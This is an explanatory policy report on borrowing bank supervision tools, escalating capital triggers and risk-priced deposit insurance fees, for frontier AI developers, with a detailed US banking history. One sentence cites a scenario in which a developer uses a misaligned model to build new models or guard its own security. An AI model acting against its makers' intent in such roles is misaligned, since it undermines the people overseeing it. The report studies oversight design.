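# Escalating supervisory triggers and risk-priced fees for frontier AI developers: what the banking record shows

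## What does it mean to supervise AI developers with escalating triggers and risk-priced fees?

Escalating supervisory triggers and risk-priced fees are two tools of bank regulation that a government could also use on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A supervisor would track a few agreed risk indicators at each company. A trigger is a measured value or defined event that obliges the supervisor to act, and the required actions grow more severe as the readings worsen. The supervisor might first require more testing, then limit what the company may do with a model, and finally order a halt. This series of actions is called a ladder of measures. The company would also pay a compulsory fee that rises with its measured risk.

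US bank regulators have used both tools for more than thirty years. Congress passed the trigger rules, known as prompt corrective action, in 1991, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, began charging riskier banks more in 1993. AI law has so far relied on other tools. The frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

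### The banking terms, on one balance sheet

A small bank might have assets of 100, mostly loans, funded by 92 from depositors and 8 from its owners. The owners' 8 is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. If borrowers default on 5, assets fall to 95, the bank still owes its depositors 92, and capital shrinks to 3. If losses reach 10, assets fall to 90 but the bank still owes 92, so the owners have nothing left and someone else has to cover the remaining 2.

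In the United States that somebody is the FDIC, assuming that its insurance covers all the deposits. It repays depositors from the deposit insurance fund, which banks pay into in advance. The FDIC therefore has money at stake in how much capital each bank holds, and the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, sorts banks into five categories by several capital ratios. Some of those ratios weight assets by how risky they are. The simplest divides capital by total assets, and on that measure alone the small bank would move through the categories like this:

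| Losses so far | Assets | Capital | Capital ÷ assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | Well capitalized (5% or more) |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 4.2% | Adequately capitalized (4% or more) |
| 5 | 95 | 3 | 3.2% | Undercapitalized (below 4%) |
| 5.5 | 94.5 | 2.5 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized (below 3%) |
| 6.5 | 93.5 | 1.5 | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalized (2% or less) |
| 10 | 90 | −2 | below zero | Insolvent: the FDIC must find 2 |

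The thresholds are so close together that a bank that is slow to admit bad loans can cross several before the supervisor sees it cross the first. A further loss of about 2 on the original 100 takes the bank from the edge of "undercapitalized" to "critically undercapitalized".

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. At a bank, this affects both creditors and owners. Creditors who will get their money back anyway are, as the FDIC puts it, "less likely to monitor its condition". Owners can lose no more than their capital. Suppose the small bank can make a bad bet, with one chance in three of gaining 10 and two chances in three of losing 10. With capital of 8, the owners would refuse it, because they would end up with 18 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 6. If earlier losses had cut their capital to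 1, the same bet would leave them with 11 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of about 3.7. They would then have every reason to take it, and two times in three the FDIC would pay 9. The basic argument for stepping in before capital runs out is that owners are most tempted to gamble when the bank is weakest.

Forbearance is a supervisor's decision to delay or soften action against a firm that it knows, or should know, is in trouble. If the supervisor closes a bank when its capital is −2, the deposit insurance fund loses 2. If it waits and the bank loses another 10, the fund loses 12. Supervisors wait because the bank sometimes recovers.

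The fee is meant to change the owners' incentives earlier. For nearly sixty years every bank paid the FDIC the same rate, so the owners in the example would have paid nothing extra for their bet, and other banks would have shared its cost. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first risk-based schedule replaced the flat rate with a range from 23 cents per $100 of deposits for the safest group to 31 cents for the riskiest. On deposits of 92, that is roughly 0.21 against 0.29 a year. A surcharge of less than 0.1 would hardly deter an owner who expects to gain 2.7 from the bet, so a fee can rise with risk and still be too small to change owners' decisions.

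Escalating triggers and risk-priced fees depend on someone gathering information about each developer. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills of the Centre for the Governance of AI explains that bank supervisors can review internal documents, interview staff at any level, look at new products before they reach the market and require changes. The work is labour-intensive. According to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Federal Reserve in 2014 had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and large banks send in some reports daily.

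### The AI terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers set different thresholds for who qualifies. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which are those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would replace the computing test with one based on the company. Their sample wording covers any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold. Banking offers some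 support for a company-based test, since a bank's capital category applies to the whole firm and takes account of losses anywhere in it.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Eight of the twelve gave conditions for halting development. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic's 2026 revision replaced earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. New York will require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define its thresholds.

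Those thresholds are AI's closest equivalent to a capital ratio. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards on a model. OpenAI's framework, as METR reproduces it, has two levels. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. The requirements therefore already escalate with capability, though OpenAI both wrote the thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

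Capability thresholds are only partly like capital ratios. A bank's capital ratio falls when its business goes badly, whereas a developer crosses a capability threshold when its research goes well, and the resulting danger depends on the safeguards around the model. A supervisor who tracked only capability would be measuring something closer to the amount of risk a bank takes than to the capital it holds to absorb losses.

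It also matters whether a model is assessed at public release or during internal use. Internal use means that the developer runs the model for its own purposes, such as writing code or training the next model, and the versions in internal use are often the most capable ones. The New York State Legislature defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer uses is not deployed, although large developers must still send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts both public release and internal use as deployment in its federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, arguing that internal models can reach dangerous thresholds before the public has access to them. A trigger that applied only at release would not cover a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan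 describe, in which a developer uses a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intend, to build new models or to watch over the company's own security.

### Three design choices

Discussions of bank-style rules for AI tend to run together three choices that a legislature could make separately.

A trigger can require the supervisor to act or merely allow it to, and US bank rules use both kinds. Once a bank is undercapitalized, it cannot pay dividends and generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, whatever its examiners think of its prospects. The rules for a significantly undercapitalized bank, which has even less capital, include an intermediate form. The FDIC manual describes a presumption that the agency will take three particular actions, including requiring the bank to raise new capital, unless it determines that they would not serve the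 purpose of the rules. The agency chooses from a list of other measures, such as dismissing directors.

Wills would put AI much nearer the discretionary end. His supervisors would begin by gathering information and spreading good practice, and could later delay a deployment or revoke a licence if they found serious risks. He argues that fixed rules would quickly become outdated in a field that moves this fast. He also acknowledges that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and deference to industry, and in the longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job. Governments can also exercise discretion without publishing any standard. ARI asserts that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

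Whether action comes in steps is a separate question from whether it is compulsory. A law that banned the release of any model above some threshold would be compulsory but have only one step. Wills's supervisor, who moves from informal guidance to tougher measures as concern grows, acts in steps but is not obliged to take them. Prompt corrective action is both stepped and largely compulsory, so it would be a mistake to credit one feature with what the other achieved. Steps are useful when readings are unreliable, as AI readings are likely to be, because a false alarm at an early step would require only a plan and some paperwork from the company, while one under a one-step rule would block a product.

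A fee can pay for supervision, fill a fund that compensates victims, or make risk expensive enough that companies take less of it. New York's fee will pay for supervision. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large frontier developers will pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of running the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027, and a developer will not pay less because it has reduced its risk. Registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

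Bank insurance premiums are meant both to fill a fund and to discourage risk, and these aims can conflict. A few years after risk-based pricing began, the fund reached its target size, and the law then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks. Garnett and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of banks paid nothing for almost ten years, so the premiums no longer put a price on their risk. Anyone who designs an AI fee has to decide whether to keep charging for risk once the fund is full.

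### Who has borrowed from banking, and how to judge the borrowing

Wills takes his two ingredients of supervision, access to information and discretion to act on it, from bank oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial services as a precedent for regulating the firm when its products change too fast to regulate one by one. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for permanent teams assigned to single developers and paid for by fees on the industry. ARI would model its examiners on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. New York's lawmakers put their AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports over an existing financial-regulatory platform. Mehta's safety buffers,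 which tighten as measured risk rises, come closest to an escalating trigger.

Most of this borrows the bank supervisor's access and judgment. The compulsory part of the model, in which a number determines when the supervisor must act, has attracted less interest, perhaps for good reason. Each banking rule needed certain conditions to work, and whether it can be applied to AI depends on whether those conditions hold there. A capital trigger needs a figure that the firm reports regularly and an outsider can check. A ladder needs steps that the supervisor has the legal power and practical means to carry out, up to taking over the bank. A risk-priced fee needs losses that somebody can estimate and, if it is to fill a fund, agreement on what the fund will pay for.

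The obvious difficulty is finding a figure for risk. Finance and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk, but frontier AI has no consensus on how to measure whether a model is safe, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes. The essay treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That may be right, but a supervisor who can choose when to act can also delay.

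## Why did bank supervisors act too late, and what did Congress require in 1991?

More than 2,900 federally insured banks and thrifts failed in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Deposit Insurance* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Thrifts, or savings and loans, took insured deposits like banks but lent mainly for housing. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) puts the cost to the deposit insurance funds at more than $125 billion.

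The fund that insured thrifts went bankrupt in 1989. Banks had a separate fund under the FDIC, and it was also heading toward insolvency. GAO (1991) counted 1,085 banks that failed or received assistance between 1980 and 1989, and reported that by the end of 1990 the bank fund held about 43 cents for every $100 of deposits it insured. A year later, when President Bush signed the reform law, the fund was about $7 billion in deficit (Pike and Thomson 1992, *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions*). Part of that fall came from recording losses that already existed. In 1991 the FDIC recorded $15.5 billion of expected losses on troubled banks that were still open, and GAO calculated that the same method would have shown a deficit a year earlier.

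Supervisors aimed to close a bank as soon as its capital was gone, which would have cost the FDIC very little if the bank's accounts were accurate. But the FDIC's losses between 1985 and 1989 averaged about 16 percent of the failed banks' assets. Delay does not explain the whole gap, because a failed bank's loans usually sell for less than their book value. Pike and Thomson cite an estimate that delay added $66 billion, in 1990 dollars and before interest, to the cost of resolving thrifts that closed from 1980 to 1990 or were likely to close later. They also cite a study of thrifts that closed between 1980 and 1988, which found that the number of months a thrift had stayed open while insolvent was the most important factor in what its closure cost.

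### Why supervisors waited

Supervisors usually knew that something was wrong. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed the files of 72 banks, drawn at random from those that had trouble meeting capital standards at the start of 1988. Examiners had already reported serious earnings problems at 71 percent of them and serious problems with loans and other assets at 61 percent. GAO concluded that supervisors should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases.

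Supervisors often held back because they hoped the bank would recover. At 14 of the banks, officials said new capital had recently arrived or was on its way, but 11 of the 14 did not improve their capital. At one bank, examiners found aggressive lending and speculative property ventures in October 1987. They settled for a board resolution because capital still exceeded 13 percent and the bank had replaced its president. Within a year, capital had fallen to 5.84 percent and assets had grown from $75 million to more than $115 million. The supervisor then sought a legally binding order, but the bank contested it, and they compromised on an informal agreement for the bank to raise about $4 million. By January 1990, the bank had raised little more than half of that, capital stood at 4.83 percent, and assets were close to $140 million.

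Supervisors who delayed out of hope may have made an honest mistake. The economist Edward Kane offered a less charitable explanation, which Pike and Thomson summarise. A bank supervisor is supposed to act as the taxpayer's agent, but it also has to satisfy a political clientele, and its officials have interests of their own. Kane argued that even officials who are not corrupt have reasons to delay. Closing a bank means defending a visible loss straight away, and perhaps fighting the bank's owners and their allies in Congress, whereas an official who waits may have changed jobs before the larger loss appears. Waiting is easier still if supervisors come to see the industry's interests as their own, which economists call capture.

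The enforcement figures are consistent with Kane's account but do not prove it. The three federal bank supervisors took 814 formal actions in 1986 and 411 in 1989, while bank failures remained high. The number fell most steeply at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and had deliberately adopted a more cooperative approach in the mid-1980s. But the agencies had practical reasons for avoiding formal action. The FDIC told GAO that it takes time and staff, especially when a bank insists on a hearing, and that an order to raise capital does not produce any capital. GAO found that banks did better when supervisors used the strongest action available. The association was statistically significant, but GAO acknowledged that it could not show conclusively that tougher action would have saved the other banks.

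Supervisors were also constrained by money. Closing an insolvent institution means paying its depositors, which a supervisor may be unable to do if its insurance fund is nearly empty. GAO called this a "bitter lesson" of the thrift failures, because owners who know that the supervisor cannot afford to close them have a strong incentive to take bigger risks.

### An insolvent bank that gambles

Suppose a bank has assets of 98 and insured deposits of 100, so it is insolvent by 2. If the supervisor closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 2. If the bank stays open, it can make a bet that gains 10 or loses 20 with equal odds.

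| | Close today | Bet wins | Bet loses | Average if the bank bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 98 | 108 | 78 | 93 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Insurer loses | 2 | 0 | 22 | 11 |

The bet loses 5 on average, so nobody would make it with their own money. The owners still want it because it raises their expected payoff from 0 to 4. It also raises the insurer's expected loss from 2 to 11.

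The table also helps to explain forbearance. Closing the bank puts a certain loss of 2 on the supervisor's record, while waiting gives an even chance of no loss. A supervisor who cares mainly about avoiding a recorded failure may therefore prefer the same gamble as the owners, even though it costs the insurance fund an extra 9 on average.

Insolvent banks could also take bigger risks by raising more deposits. GAO described risky and sometimes insolvent banks that attracted deposits from all over the country simply by offering higher interest rates. A bank barred only from paying dividends could still grow this way, so the reformers also wanted limits on growth and deposit rates.

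### GAO's call for earlier triggers

In 1988 the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed tying the supervisor's response to a bank's financial condition. Supervisors would interfere less with sound banks and more with weak ones, and would have to close a bank at or near insolvency. By early 1991 several similar proposals were circulating, most of which relied on capital alone.

GAO thought this would be too late. Among its 72 banks, weak management had typically led to poor lending, poor lending to bad loans, and bad loans to losses, and only then did capital fall. In March 1991 it proposed four "tripwires", each of which would oblige supervisors to act:

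- Unsafe practices at a bank that still looked healthy, such as missing loan documents or a failure to follow its own lending policy, would bring a compulsory plan and limits on growth and deposit rates.
- Serious deterioration in loans or earnings would add restrictions on dividends and possibly fines.
- Capital below the regulatory minimum would force the bank to raise more, and would start an analysis of what it would fetch in liquidation.
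- Capital close to exhaustion, perhaps at 2 percent of assets, would put the bank in the government's hands.

GAO also sketched how a trigger based on bad loans might work. If a bank's nonperforming assets, mostly loans on which borrowers had stopped paying, reached 100 percent of its capital, it would have to tighten its lending, slow its growth and hold more capital than the usual minimum. If it had not fixed its problems within a set time, such as six months, its supervisor would have to recommend a higher insurance premium. At 150 percent, the supervisor would also restrict dividends and the use of deposits brought in by brokers. Supervisors could depart from the schedule but would have to explain why in writing.

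GAO accepted that examiners might be unable to judge how risky a particular loan was, but said they could check whether the bank had a written lending policy, followed it and kept complete credit files. Similarly, an AI supervisor that cannot measure how safe a model is could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

The banking agencies agreed that they should act earlier but opposed almost all the proposals that would have required them to. The FDIC argued that capital lags behind a bank's condition only because banks measure it infrequently, and that no automatic scheme could suit the variety of troubled banks. The OCC doubted that anyone could quantify management quality. The Federal Reserve worried that more formal action would make relations with bankers more adversarial. GAO replied that predictable rules might make relations less adversarial, since bankers would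 know in advance what action to expect.

Later in 1991, GAO applied its proposed tripwires to the Bank of New England group and told Congress that they would have required the OCC to act as early as 1985, and more forcefully by 1987 at the latest. GAO was testing its own proposal on a case whose outcome it already knew. By then, the banking committees of both houses had approved bills that basically adopted the approach.

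### How section 38 works

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of December 1991 split GAO's scheme between two sections of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The capital triggers became prompt corrective action, in section 38, and the triggers for unsafe practices and deteriorating loans went into section 39.

Section 38 uses several ratios because each one misses something. The total risk-based ratio adds some weaker buffers, such as loan-loss reserves and long-term debt that ranks behind other creditors, to owners' capital and divides the total by assets weighted for risk. The tier 1 ratio counts mostly owners' capital. The leverage ratio, the simple measure used for the small bank earlier, leaves out the risk weights. After the 2008 crisis, the agencies added a ratio for common equity, the strictest definition of capital. A bank must meet every minimum, so one with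 good risk-based ratios but a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is undercapitalized.

The original thresholds below are those in GAO's 2007 review. The current ones are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Category | Original, % (total / tier 1 / leverage) | Current, % (total / tier 1 / common equity / leverage) | What must happen | What the supervisor may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
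| Well capitalized | 10 / 6 / 5 or more | 10 / 8 / 6.5 / 5 or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized | Downgrade the bank one category for unsafe practices |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 / 4 / 4 or more | 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4 or more | Same dividend rule; brokered deposits only with an FDIC waiver | Apply some of the rules for undercapitalized banks if practices are unsafe |
| Undercapitalized | Below any of the above | Below any of the above | Capital restoration plan; limits on growth, acquisitions, branches and new business | Add measures from the next category |
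| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 / 3 / 3 on any | Below 6 / 4 / 3 / 3 on any | At least one measure from a statutory list; no executive bonuses or raises without approval | Choose further measures, such as shrinking the bank or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The same | Receiver or conservator within 90 days; no payments on subordinated debt after 60 | Take another course if the FDIC agrees |

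Tangible equity is roughly owners' capital minus assets, such as goodwill, that would be worth little in a sale. A receiver winds up or sells a failed bank, while a conservator runs it temporarily.

Small banks that qualify can now avoid most of these calculations by opting for a single leverage ratio. Those that opt in and exceed the required ratio count as well capitalized. The agencies lowered that requirement from 9 to 8 percent in a recent rule, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio*.

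Congress let the agencies set most of the capital thresholds. Under the U.S. Code, the threshold for "critically undercapitalized" cannot be lower than 2 percent of total assets or, generally, higher than 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. With a minimum leverage ratio of 4 percent, the agencies could have chosen anything from 2 to 2.6 percent. They chose 2 percent, which gives the insurance fund the least protection the law allows.

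A capital restoration plan must set capital targets for each year and describe what business the bank will do in the meantime. The supervisor may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic, it is likely to succeed and it would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. The last condition rules out the gamble in the example above. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan, up to the lesser of 5 percent of the bank's assets and the amount needed to restore its capital. Owners who would otherwise lose only what they had invested may therefore have to pay more.

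Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank's average assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. After that, assets may grow only in line with the plan, and only if the capital ratio is rising fast enough. A bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out faces the measures for significantly undercapitalized banks, even if its capital has not fallen further.

At that stage, the law presumes three measures: a sale of shares or a merger, restrictions on dealings with affiliated companies, and a ban on unusually high deposit rates. Supervisors can also make the bank dismiss managers who had been in office for more than 180 days before it became undercapitalized, but this power does not cover someone who arrived recently to rescue the bank.

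### One bank on its way down

Suppose the small bank from the previous section, which had deposits of 92, has a leverage ratio of 3.2 percent on March 31. That makes it undercapitalized. If every deadline is counted from March 31, its plan is generally due by May 15, and the supervisor then has until about July 14 to respond.

On June 30, before the answer comes, the ratio is 2.6 percent. The bank is significantly undercapitalized, and the supervisor should be pressing it to sell shares or find a buyer. By September 30 the ratio is 1.6 percent, all of it tangible equity, and the bank is critically undercapitalized. It needs the FDIC's written approval for any major transaction outside its usual business and any material change in its accounting methods. Payments on its subordinated debt stop on November 29, and the supervisor has until December 29 to appoint a receiver or conservator.

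The supervisor can put that off for up to 90 more days if it documents its reasons and the FDIC agrees that some other action would cost the fund less in the long run. The two agencies can repeat the decision. A stricter rule applies 270 days after the bank became critically undercapitalized, in this case on June 27. If the bank's capital is still at the critical level on average over the following calendar quarter, from July to September, the supervisor must appoint a receiver.

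Even then, there is an exception for a bank that has positive net worth, is profitable or has sustainably improving earnings, is reducing its share of bad loans and is substantially complying with its plan. The heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. Without that exception, the bank can stay open for at most about a year after it became critically undercapitalized and 18 months after it first became undercapitalized. This is a long time for an insolvent bank to stay open, although the rules limit its growth and its payments to owners throughout.

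A bank may skip capital categories as it weakens. GAO reported in 2007 that Rock Hill Bank and Trust was well capitalized at the end of March 2002 and critically undercapitalized at the end of June. The FDIC notified the bank of the restrictions that now applied, and about two months later it agreed to a takeover by another institution. The final stage of the rules worked quickly, but the earlier stages, which are meant to change a bank's behaviour while it still has capital to lose, never took effect.

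Pike and Thomson found a similar weakness before the rules took effect. They applied the proposed thresholds to figures for March 1992, and 291 commercial banks fell into the three lowest categories, while the FDIC's list of problem banks had 981. On average, the 117 savings and loans in the critical category already had liabilities exceeding their assets by about 2.5 percent of assets.

Section 38 also lets supervisors act when a bank's capital looks better than its management. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a supervisor can treat a bank with unsafe practices more or less as if it were one capital category lower. Supervisors do not have to use this power, and they cannot use it to place a bank in the critical category, so unsafe practices alone cannot start the 90-day clock for closure.

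### Rules for closing a bank and reviewing the loss

The 1991 Act also required the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs the deposit insurance fund least. Under this least-cost rule, the FDIC must compare the expected cost of liquidation with the bids it receives. If a failed bank has insured deposits of 100 and assets that would fetch 85, liquidation would cost the FDIC 15 before expenses. If another bank would take over both the deposits and the assets for a payment of 10 from the FDIC, the FDIC should accept. The rule makes it harder to protect uninsured creditors, though it cannot recover what the bank lost while supervisors waited.

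Another provision affects the career incentives that Kane described. When a bank failure causes a "material" loss to the insurance fund, the supervisor's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must investigate why it happened and how the agency handled the bank. The agency must release the report to anyone who asks, with limited deletions. A material loss originally meant more than $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. Since 2014 the threshold has generally been $50 million. Officials who delay now risk a public account of the delay if the bank's failure causes a material loss, but there is no such review if the bank survives.

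Congress also required annual full on-site examinations of most banks. In 1986 the average gap between examinations had reached 609 days, long enough for a bank's weak loans to get much worse before examiners saw them. The Act also required deposit insurance premiums to vary with risk.

### What became of the early triggers

Section 39 was meant to identify banks' problems before they reduced capital. The version Congress passed in 1991 covered management, pay and internal controls. It also required the agencies to set a maximum ratio of "classified" assets (those examiners had marked as doubtful or weak) to capital, and a minimum level of earnings high enough to absorb losses without reducing capital. Both requirements were close to what GAO had asked for.

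The agencies proposed quantitative standards in November 1993, but many commenters replied that no single standard could suit every bank. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement for both numbers and let the agencies issue guidelines instead of binding regulations. The final version appeared in the Federal Register as *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1996). Under these guidelines, a bank should review its assets periodically, compare problem assets with capital, take "appropriate corrective action" and report to its board, but no ratio requires the supervisor to act.

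The agencies argued that these standards would reveal emerging problems better than fixed ratios could, and a bank with an unusual but sound business might well have failed a crude ratio test. But the agencies also said the guidelines reflected what they had long expected of banks and would not change examinations or ratings. Commenters agreed that well-run banks would not have to alter their practices. Standards that changed so little seem unlikely to have corrected the delays GAO had found under the old expectations.

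Section 39 still requires action in one case. If a supervisor asks a bank for a plan to correct a failing, and the bank does not submit an acceptable one or does not carry it out, the supervisor must issue a public order. However, the supervisor decides whether to ask for a plan. GAO's 1996 review found that the guidelines set no clear, objective criteria for unsafe practices and did not tie them to any mandatory action. Congress had required supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell too low, although GAO had warned that this would happen too late. It left the response to earlier warnings to the judgment of the same agencies that had been slow to act on them in the 1980s.

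## Did the 1991 rules reduce losses from bank failures?

Congress gave prompt corrective action one stated purpose, to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. The evidence that the rules achieved this is weak. When bank failures became common again after 2007, the fund lost more on each failed bank, relative to the bank's size, than it had in the 1980s. But fewer banks failed than would be expected in such a deep recession, and the rules may have helped by encouraging banks to hold more capital.

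### Would the rules have helped in the 1980s?

In 1992, before the rules took effect, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published Gilbert's *The Effects of Legislating Prompt Corrective Action on the Bank Insurance Fund*. It tests the assumption behind the rules that weak banks gamble. If they do, a bank that stays open longer with little capital should cost the fund more when it fails. Gilbert took 854 commercial banks that failed between 1985 and 1990 and grouped them by how long their capital had been below 5 percent of assets.

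| Time below 5% before failure | Banks | Change in assets in last year | Paid a dividend in last year | Loss ÷ assets at failure | Loss ÷ assets a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five quarters or more | 374 | −14.5% | 6% | 27.4% | 22.0% |
| Two to four quarters | 302 | −11.2% | 25% | 26.9% | 21.5% |
| Less than that | 178 | +2.5% | 45% | 26.3% | 25.2% |

As a share of assets at failure, losses were slightly higher at banks that had been short of capital for longer, but the differences are not statistically significant. They are also misleading, because the weakest banks had been shrinking. If a bank's assets shrink from $100 million to $85 million in its last year and its failure costs the fund $22 million, the loss is 26 percent of its final assets but 22 percent of its assets a year earlier. As a share of assets a year before failure, losses were lower at the banks that had been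 weak for longest than at those whose capital had held up until near the end.

Gilbert looked for the expected pattern in several other ways. Valuing securities at market prices and subtracting likely losses on bad loans put far more banks in the weakest group but did not change the result. A bank's capital ratio a year before failure also did not predict the fund's loss once the analysis allowed for bad loans, location and other differences. Finally, Gilbert found no banks that were obviously gambling, meaning those that had been short of capital for at least five quarters but still grew and paid dividends in their final year.

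Gilbert concluded that bank supervisors had already been restraining weak banks, which raised doubts about how much the new law could save. The study of thrifts that Pike and Thomson cite, however, found that closing a thrift cost more the longer it had stayed open while insolvent. The case for a closure deadline may therefore have been much stronger for thrifts than for commercial banks. Alternatively, some of the banks that looked sound until their last months may have been slower to recognize their losses. Gilbert's adjusted measure of capital would capture only part of those unrecognized losses.

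The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter of the agency's history of the period, reports a more direct test, in which researchers applied the 1991 closure deadlines to banks that got into trouble between 1980 and 1992. Under those deadlines, 343 of the banks that failed, about a fifth of all failures, would have had to close an average of 174 days sooner. Closing them on time would have saved about $825 million, which is 8 percent of what those banks cost the fund and 2 percent of the cost of all bank failures in the period. Six large banks account for about 60 percent of the saving.

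If the deadlines had been in force, they might also have closed 143 weak banks that survived, with combined assets of about $11 billion. Many of these banks raised new capital within a year of the date they would have had to close, so under threat of closure they might have raised it sooner and stayed open.

The estimate of $825 million is far smaller than the $66 billion that delay supposedly added to the cost of thrift failures, partly because the FDIC's researchers counted only the cost of funding and running the banks for the extra months. They left out any bad loans the banks made in that time. Over those months the 343 banks' combined equity fell from about $220 million to minus $1.6 billion, but the researchers judged that much of this loss was already hidden in the banks' assets when the deadline passed. Even if the whole recorded fall was avoidable, it equaled only about 4 percent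 of the cost of all the failures.

According to the FDIC, the steps before closure would not have changed much either, because supervisors had usually restricted troubled banks before the new rules would have required it. The FDIC supervised 131 of the banks that would have closed sooner and had enforcement records for 127. At 101 of those 127, it had begun formal enforcement an average of 419 days before the rules would have closed the bank. The economists Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren reached a similar conclusion about the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

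An enforcement action 419 days before closure could still have been late, because by the closing date a bank has had almost no capital for months. The figures leave out national banks, which made up 201 of the 343, because the FDIC had no enforcement data for them. In the six states with the most closures, the OCC closed 38 percent of its failed banks later than the 1991 rules would have allowed, compared with 17 percent for the states' own regulators. Before December 1989, the OCC would not close a bank until it had used up its loan-loss reserves as well as its equity. A closure deadline would have made more difference at the OCC than the overall averages suggest.

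### The quiet years

The rules seemed to work for more than a decade after 1992. A 1998 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago described them favourably, and Aggarwal and Jacques found that banks' capital ratios rose after the Act. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007.

But the economy recovered over the same years. When an economy grows, borrowers repay their loans, profits add to capital and few banks fail, whatever the rules are. The international standards known as Basel I, which came into force in the early 1990s, also gave banks a reason to raise capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes prompt corrective action as largely untested before 2007.

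### What happened after 2007

Congress asked GAO for that report after the financial crisis. GAO identified 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010, and recorded what had happened to each by the end of that period.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized, on the FDIC's list of problem banks, or both | 223 |
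| Merged or wound up at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open, no longer undercapitalized and not on the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with losses ranging from 1 to 87 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever appearing in the three lowest categories, as Silicon Valley Bank would in 2023. GAO compared these 25 with the banks that had been through prompt corrective action. The median loss was 29.1 percent of assets for the 25 banks and 27.7 percent for those that had been through the process. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had been through the process, but the difference was not statistically significant.

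The process may still have reduced losses, because a modest saving would be hard to detect with only 25 banks in one group. A saving of 1 to 3 percentage points would be worth roughly $3 million to $8 million at a bank with $263 million in assets, the median size of those that went through the process. GAO could also only partly adjust for differences between the two groups. The banks that skipped the process were generally larger and included Washington Mutual, the country's biggest savings and loan. GAO thought these banks may have had more capital but fewer assets they could sell quickly, and may have relied more on deposits that could be withdrawn suddenly.

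The finding that every failure caused a loss also partly reflects how failure is defined. When a supervisor intervenes early enough to protect the fund, the bank usually merges with another or winds itself up, so it never counts as a failure. If prompt corrective action did what Congress intended, the evidence should be among the 46 banks that disappeared at little cost and the 30 that recovered. These 76 banks are 13 percent of the 569, and some of them might have done as well without the rules.

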